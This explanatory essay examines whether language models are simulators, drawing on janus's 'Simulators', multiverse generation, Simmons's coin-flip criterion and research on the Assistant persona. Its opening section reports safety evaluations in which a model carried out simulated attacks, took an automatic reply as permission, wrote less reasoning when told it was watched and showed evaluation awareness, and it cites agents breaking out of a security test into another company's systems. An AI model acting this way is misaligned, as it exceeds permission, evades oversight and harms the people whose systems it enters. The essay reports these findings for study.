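Astra and Sol ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's Codex simulation, where Astra received fewer serious flags. Both results can be correct, because the tasks and the behaviours counted were different. Neither result gives a general rate of misbehaviour for either model.

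Small changes to AISI's test also affected the results. When AISI stated that everything not on a list was out of scope, complete attacks became much less common, though they still occurred occasionally. Astra's outputs often included a request for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. An automatic refusal might have produced a different rate. AISI had also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the 29.2 per cent applies to the model without them.

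The results also depend on the decoding settings. Top-p sampling removed every ghost from the visitor story, and it could also remove a rare first step towards a harmful action. A count of zero under one setting therefore doesn't show that the count would be zero under another.

More rollouts reduce sampling error but don't correct for differences between the test and real use. AISI names simulation awareness as its main limitation, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently. Suppose a model recognises the test in 80 per cent of runs and misbehaves in 1 per cent of those, but in 20 per cent of the rest. The measured rate would settle at 4.8 per cent however many runs the testers added, while the rate in real use would be 20 per cent. The error could also go the other way, if a model attacks more readily when its surroundings seem unreal. The problem may be growing.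 OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

A model's written reasoning might reveal whether it had recognised a test, but some models now write little reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes wrote much less when told that someone was monitoring its reasoning. According to Financial Express, some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning at all, so there were no sentences to resample.

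AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents such as one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One such incident proves that the behaviour can happen on real systems, just as one success proves a capability. To estimate how often it happens, researchers would also need to know how many comparable runs ended without an incident.

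## In what sense the model is a simulator

The main argument for calling a language model a simulator comes from "Simulators", an essay that a writer using the name janus published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Its main example is GPT-3, a base model. Simmons first came across the idea in this essay, and *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (Milička, 2024) recommends a version of it to linguists.

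### The argument in "Simulators"

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, early writers on AI risk imagined three kinds of system: agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders, and oracles that answer questions. A base model fits none of them well. When asked to write a poem about trees, it may continue the request as if it were part of a document, because it was trained only to predict text.

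janus proposes a different category and argues for it in three steps. Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, training pushes the model towards the probabilistic rule behind its data. If a program then runs this rule forward, the results become harder to distinguish from the training texts as the model improves. For janus, running a learned rule forward in this way is simulation.

The essay compares the rule to the laws of physics.

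| Physical world | Text generation |
|---|---|
| The laws of physics | The transition rule |
| The present state of the world | The text so far |
| One step of time | One new token |
| People, planets and other things in the world | Simulacra |

The analogy is meant to prevent the common mistake of attributing a character's failure to the model. One student can fail an exam that another passes under the same laws of physics, so the failure isn't evidence about those laws. Likewise, janus argues, a wrong answer from GPT-3 is evidence about one text and the character writing in it, and a different opening may lead to a character who answers correctly. In one case janus describes, a user got a poor answer from GPT-3, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer, and got a good one.

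Milička therefore argues that researchers should take "large language models can" do something to mean that someone has found a simulated character who can do it, and "large language models cannot" to mean only that nobody has found one yet.

The same separation applies to goals. A model trained only to predict can simulate characters with any aim, including two enemies in one scene, and can end the scene without regard to what either of them wants. A person who had to predict the text of an old manuscript might call the library that owns it. Training gives a base model no reason to take actions like this to improve its predictions, because it only compares each prediction with a token that someone has already written and never scores the consequences of the model's output.

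### What randomness adds

A language model with random sampling can continue the same prompt in many ways, whereas Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, has only one future for each starting position. The visitor story ends in an arrest 26 per cent of the time, so the probability that exactly one of two rollouts ends in an arrest is $2 \times 0.26 \times 0.74 = 0.38$. A single story in which the visitor goes free shows that this ending is possible but little about how likely it is, so it can't be treated as the model's prediction.

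The mistake matters less when the outcome distribution is narrow. If 99 rollouts in 100 give the same answer, a single rollout is probably representative. But even the full distribution describes only what follows from one context. If the opening came from a police report instead of a story, the model might give a very different probability of an arrest.

### Language models as multiverse generators

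An earlier paper, *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), centres on the many histories and calls the tree of continuations below a prompt a multiverse. It takes the idea from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett. On that interpretation, when a measurement has several possible results, all of them happen, each in a separate branch of the universe containing an observer who sees only that result.

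Reynolds and McDonell distinguish two sources of branching. Interpretational multiplicity means that several present situations fit the text, as when a mysterious mentor could be good or evil. Dynamic multiplicity means that several futures could follow from the same situation, such as whether the hero escapes. In the visitor story, uncertainty about who the visitor is is interpretational, and uncertainty about whether that visitor is arrested is dynamic. The earlier calculation gave a variance of 0.084 for the visitor and 0.108 for the ending, so 44 per cent of the variance in arrests comes from uncertainty about the visitor's identity.

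They also built a writing tool on this idea that used GPT-3 to generate text. The program kept several continuations of each passage and displayed them as a tree. Writers could collapse, search, or bookmark branches, or read a single path as an ordinary story.

A program that branches after a fixed number of tokens wastes computation wherever only one word makes sense. Reynolds and McDonell therefore suggest adaptive branching, which draws different tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the program would need at least two of the three visitors, but it would usually create only one branch where a single token has a probability of 0.99. The method finds places where the wording can vary, though many uncertain tokens do not change the outcome.

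Five people tested the tool and wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages. Three of them reported a new sense of creative freedom, but the researchers did not compare the tool with an ordinary writing program. They also found that poor design could easily damage a writer's sense of ownership. The tool also let writers merge branches or join them in a loop, neither of which happens in plain generation.

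Choosing among branches also changes how often each outcome appears. Suppose a writer generates three openings each time and keeps one about a spy whenever one appears. The chance of a spy story rises from 30 per cent to $1 - 0.7^3 = 66$ per cent. A story published after this kind of selection is poor evidence of what the model usually produces, though it is evidence of what the model can produce with a writer's help.

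The comparison with quantum mechanics has limits. In the many-worlds interpretation every branch is real, whereas a computer generates only the branches someone asks for, and the others exist only as probabilities. Quantum branches can also interfere with one another before they separate, while the probabilities of different texts simply add up. Milička prefers the idea of possible worlds from literary theory, in which each new token makes some worlds accessible and rules out others. This idea suits stories better because a world can be possible without anyone having written it.

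### How far the physics analogy goes

A page of text leaves out nearly everything about the scene it describes, whereas the state of a simulated solar system includes the position and speed of every planet. janus acknowledges that the text is usually far from enough to determine what the real writer would put next, and describes such simulations as partly observed, with details filled in when they are needed for the text.

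For example, a story may mention a locked drawer on page 1 and open it on page 50. A conventional simulation would fix what is in the drawer at the start. A language model may leave the contents undecided until page 50 and then sample a letter or a gun. A perfect predictor can settle a hidden fact gradually without changing the probability of any text, as with Ann and Ben. Real models are imperfect, so the contents of the drawer may contradict something on page 10.

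In a physical theory with random laws, a probability of one half can describe a real chance event. A language model's probabilities mix chance with ignorance, such as not knowing what is in a drawer in the scene. janus also accepts this, and treats hidden causes that no observation could reveal as equivalent to randomness in the laws. That is reasonable for predicting text, but it means we can't read the model's probabilities as the chances of events in the scene the text describes.

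The rule also contains facts about the world, unlike the laws of physics. A model's weights encode the capital of France, and every character who names Paris as the capital relies on them. Knowledge therefore belongs partly to the model and partly to the character, as janus concedes in remarking that the laws and the state play different roles in physics and language models. Milička gives examples of limits that come from the model. A simulated mathematician may fail to count the letters in a word, because the network receives tokens instead of letters. A simulated human may wrongly expect to have long-term memory.

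Finally, the rule describes how texts develop, and events in texts don't always unfold as they do in the world. In fiction, one careless mistake tends to bring down an arrogant villain. Milička notes that simulated characters may expect events to follow literary clichés. A model that simulates stories well by reproducing such patterns may therefore simulate real crime poorly.

### Whether a forecast needs a simulation

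Critics object that a good forecast need not come from simulating the process that produces the outcome. Ancient astronomers could predict eclipses from a repeating cycle of about 18 years without calculating the Moon's motion. Similarly, a network may predict an author's next word from patterns that have nothing in common with the author's thinking. Imitating the author could hardly work for some predictions. For example, a hash function turns a password into a string from which it is very hard to recover the password. If a web page prints the string before the password, the writer still started with the password and computed the string from it, so imitating those steps doesn't help predict the password from the string alone.

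Defenders reply that the objection is about a single pass through the network, while their claim is about the whole loop, in which a program repeatedly draws a token and adds it to the text. One pass gives one set of probabilities, which is a prediction. The simulation is the sequence of texts that the loop produces. On this reading, calling the model a simulator implies nothing about how the network calculates its probabilities. In particular, it doesn't imply that the network contains a small model of the writer's brain.

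This answer is right, but it makes the claim much weaker. Many programs repeatedly apply a rule to a state. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, looks ahead through possible positions, but we learn little from calling it a simulator of chess players. Defenders answer that a language model differs because it learned its rule from records of what people did. Given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, AlphaZero continues with the moves it rates best, while a model trained to predict his games would continue more as he would.

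In the useful sense, a language model is a simulator if it runs a rule forward and the results match some body of records. Every model that generates text token by token meets the first condition. The second has to be tested for each model and each kind of outcome, and it often fails in the experiments with dice, surveys and text games.

There is evidence that transformers internally represent belief states about hidden processes. This suggests that, at least for simple sequences, they represent more information than they need to predict the next token, though this is still far from simulating a mind.

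### Whether the word adds anything

Critics also object that the simulator view adds nothing to "next-token prediction". Strictly speaking, they are right, because the transition rule and the decoding rule together determine the probability of every text, and calling the model a "simulator" doesn't change any of these probabilities. Some defenders accept this and say that the term is a convenient summary.

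A summary can still help, because few people who had only the formula would think to ask GPT-3 how a very clever AI would answer a question. The simulator view also gives researchers a reason to regenerate a reply before drawing conclusions from it, and to try other prompts before reporting that a model can't do a task. Astral Codex Ten leaves open whether the view offers more than that for AI safety.

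Calling a model a simulator can also mislead, because it sounds like a claim about what the system fundamentally is and suggests that the model will keep behaving like its training texts in new situations. As janus points out, many different rules can fit the same training data but differ outside it. It is safer to say that a model produces simulations of certain things under certain conditions.

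### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a writer can require more ability than the writer has. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A predictor given only "8633" has to factor it, and for large enough numbers no known method on an ordinary computer can do this in a reasonable time.

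The argument extends to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the researchers couldn't have known before the experiment. An author may spend an hour on a few lines of verse, while the network has a fixed number of layers for each token. The model also has to predict human errors. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone so well that she can guess which mistakes he will make and perform them. She can do this without being as prone to error as he is.

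He concludes that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, and that a model that became good at this task would probably not think as people do. He therefore ends the essay by saying that these models are neither imitators nor simulators.

Readers objected in the comments that the argument is about the training task, while the title is about the trained models. A task can reward superhuman prediction without any model achieving it. The actress's skill lies in prediction, but what she does on stage is still imitation. In 2022, janus made a point similar to Yudkowsky's, that what a model can learn from its data isn't limited to the ability of the best writer in it. Yudkowsky's argument therefore does little to weaken the claim about the loop, though it does count against the idea that the network must contain something like the writer.

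Simulating a text in reading order can be harder than writing it. If a web page lists a number followed by its two prime factors, the program that produced it could have picked the primes first and multiplied them. A language model that generates the page in order must produce the number first and then factor it. If it can't, its rollouts will contain wrong factors. The difficulty disappears if the model can write out the two primes in its reasoning before it starts the list.

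When a model imitates a person less capable than itself, a weak performance may reflect the role rather than the model's own ability. Milička cites a study he co-wrote, which found that language models can lower their apparent cognitive abilities to fit a persona.

### A formal test with a coin

Simmons's criterion for deciding when a language model simulates something involves four things. The referent is the thing simulated, here a fair coin. The simulator is the language model with its sampling function. The observer is a person who writes the prompts and interprets the output. The simulacrum is the likeness of a coin that appears to the observer when the simulation works.

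The observer begins with a causal model of the coin, a description of what determines its result. Before the toss, the coin is in either a state that will lead to heads or a state that will lead to tails. The observer can't tell these states apart and gives each a probability of one half. The observer also has a set of prompts, such as "flip a coin" and "toss a coin", and a translation $\tau$ that says which outputs count as which results. The model simulates the coin for this observer if

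$$M_O(\text{Pr}_O) = \tau\big(M_L(\text{Pr}_L)\big)$$

The left side gives the probabilities of heads and tails under the observer's model of the coin. The right side gives the probabilities of the language model's outputs after the observer has translated those outputs into heads and tails, averaged over the observer's prompts and the random numbers. Simmons calls this causal abstractive simulation because the observer's simple model must be a correct abstraction of a far more complicated system.

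An exact match is rare, so he also allows an approximate version, in which the distance between the two sides must be less than some chosen $\varepsilon$. The table uses total variation distance. "Top-2" is top-k sampling with $k = 2$.

| Probabilities after every prompt | Sampling | Distance from a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| "Heads" 0.51, "Tails" 0.49 | Greedy | 0.5 |
| "Heads" 0.51, "Tails" 0.49 | Top-2 | 0.01 |
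| "Heads" 0.9, "Tails" 0.1 | Top-2 | 0.4 |
| "Heads" 0.5, "Tails" 0.5 | Top-2 | 0 |

Simmons checked the first two rows by experiment and measured distances of 0.500 and 0.0106. The distances in the other two rows follow from the probabilities. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the second and fourth combinations would count as simulations of a fair coin.

In another of Simmons's examples, the model gives "H" and "T" a probability of 0.5 each. It fails to simulate a coin flip for an observer who accepts only the full words "Heads" and "Tails", but succeeds for one who also accepts the letters. Simmons therefore treats simulation as relative to an observer. Two researchers can disagree about whether a model simulates a survey respondent because they translate its answers differently, and the formula would show where their translations differ.

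Real models often fail the test, as the earlier experiments with biased coins showed, but the criterion also has weaknesses. It compares the language model with the observer's beliefs, so someone who wrongly thought that coins land heads 90 per cent of the time would accept the model in the third row as a perfect simulation. A model can also pass the test for a single toss without simulating a series correctly. If it alternated heads and tails, starting with either at random, each toss would have the right probability, but the tosses would not be independent. To rule this out, the observer's model has to include the whole series.

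Simmons also leaves out interventions, although the framework allows them. An observer could place the coin heads up and ask which side is up. A system that simulated the coin's causes would answer "heads", but one that had only learned the frequencies of tosses might still answer "tails" half the time. Without tests like this, the criterion reduces to a comparison of two distributions.

### What post-training changes

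The argument in "Simulators" depends on the model being trained to match a body of text, but most post-training has other aims. The loop stays the same after post-training, but what the model then simulates, if anything, is an open question.

On one view, which Astral Codex Ten adopted soon after ChatGPT appeared, the model simulates a single character. Rewarding it for helpful answers makes it play a helpful assistant nearly all the time, rather than turning it into an oracle or a genie. By this account, the assistant calls itself a language model because training rewarded that answer, and it would claim to be Darth Vader if training had rewarded that instead.

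Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, which trains an AI assistant, developed this idea more fully in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters during its first training, and post-training then elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. This means that a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story that the model generates. They conclude that developers should reason about the Assistant partly as they would about a person, and add good examples of AI characters to the training data.

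The reward formula from the section on simulated frequencies shows when selection would be an exact description. Suppose the base model is a mixture of characters $s$ with probabilities $P(s)$, every answer reveals who is writing, and all answers by one character earn the same reward $r_s$. The best distribution then keeps each character's own way of writing and changes only the weights:

$$P^*(s) = \frac{P(s)\, e^{r_s/\beta}}{Z}$$

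Here is an invented example with $\beta = 0.2$.

| Character | Share in the base model | Reward | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient expert | 0.05 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary forum user | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Troll | 0.15 | −1 | 0.0001 |

After this training, the model simulates the expert more often, but the expert's writing doesn't change. The model is still a simulator in janus's sense, though it now mostly simulates experts.

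Real rewards also distinguish between answers by the same character. Suppose the expert solves a kind of problem 40 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. With the same $\beta$, the formula raises the success rate to 99 per cent. The training texts may contain no expert that reliable. The further this kind of training goes, the less its result resembles a selection from existing characters. The persona account is therefore more convincing for an assistant's manner than for its skill at mathematics or programming.

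A second part of janus's argument also no longer holds after reinforcement learning. Base-model training never scores the consequences of an output, but reinforcement learning often scores a whole rollout by its result, so it can favour planning towards a goal. If a trained system pursues a goal, that goal could belong to the Assistant character, or it could be a feature of the network that also shows up in other characters.

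### Evidence on the Assistant's special place

Several studies from 2026 suggest that the Assistant mostly remains when a model is asked to play a pirate. If the Assistant were one character among many equals, the pirate should replace it.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) prompted three open models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, to play 275 roles, from editor to jester. It computed a direction for each role in the models' activation space and examined where the default Assistant lies among them. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), these directions differ mainly along an axis associated with the Assistant.

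*Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features. Features linked to the Assistant's traits and identity were active when the model played a role in conversation, but not when it wrote characters in a story. When the researchers changed the trait features and some of the identity features, the role-play changed but the story characters did not. Another set of features, which the researchers associate with immersive simulation, was active in both role-play and stories but almost absent from the Assistant's normal replies. A pirate in a chat is therefore more like the Assistant playing a pirate, while a pirate in a novel seems to be a separate character.

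Research on self-recognition supports the same view. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports that post-trained models, unlike base models, can detect when they are generating a text themselves. The researchers also prompted a model as the Assistant and measured its log loss on text it had written in another role. The loss began well above normal and fell as the text went on. We would expect this from a mixture that starts with a very high probability on one writer, because shifting the weight to another writer takes many tokens of evidence.

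*ANIMASK* (2026) examined what this does to simulated stories. It stopped 40 books and scripts partway through, had six models play the characters from there, and compared each of the 3,846 decisions with the one the model made without the persona. In about three quarters of them, the model's default choice was already one that the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the default was more cautious. The replayed stories were also consistently less emotionally intense than the originals and left more conflicts unresolved.

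If a model's continuation differed from the author's in only one story, that would mean little, because the author's continuation is only one of many that could have followed. Differences in the same direction across 40 stories are harder to explain by chance. Researchers would need to compare base models with their post-trained versions on the same stories to attribute this pattern to post-training. But the result already shows that these simulators affect how their characters behave, which a faithful simulator of the author's world would not do.

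### Characters without an original

We can compare a simulated coin toss or survey with a real one, but the Assistant had no original when developers first trained it. Milička argues that "simulation" is the wrong word in such cases, since nothing in the world exists for the character to resemble, and prefers to speak of an entity based on a model. Simmons's criterion would still work if the observer had a definite idea of how a helpful assistant should behave, for instance from a company's published guidelines. It would then measure how well the character meets a specification.

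Philosophers also disagree about whether such characters exist in any serious sense. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) rejects what it calls illusionism about characters and defends realism. It draws on Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. On Dennett's view, something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it lets us predict and explain what it does. The paper considers it at least plausible that characters in chatbot conversations meet this standard and persist psychologically through a conversation. It distinguishes them from fictional characters such as Frodo, who can't answer a reader's questions.

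Sampling makes it harder to say which pattern is the real one. A character may be consistent throughout one conversation but quite different when the user starts again from the same prompt. In that case, the beliefs attributed to the character predict the rest of that conversation but not the new one. The Assistant's manner varies much less between conversations started from the same prompt, so the beliefs attributed to it would help to predict both.
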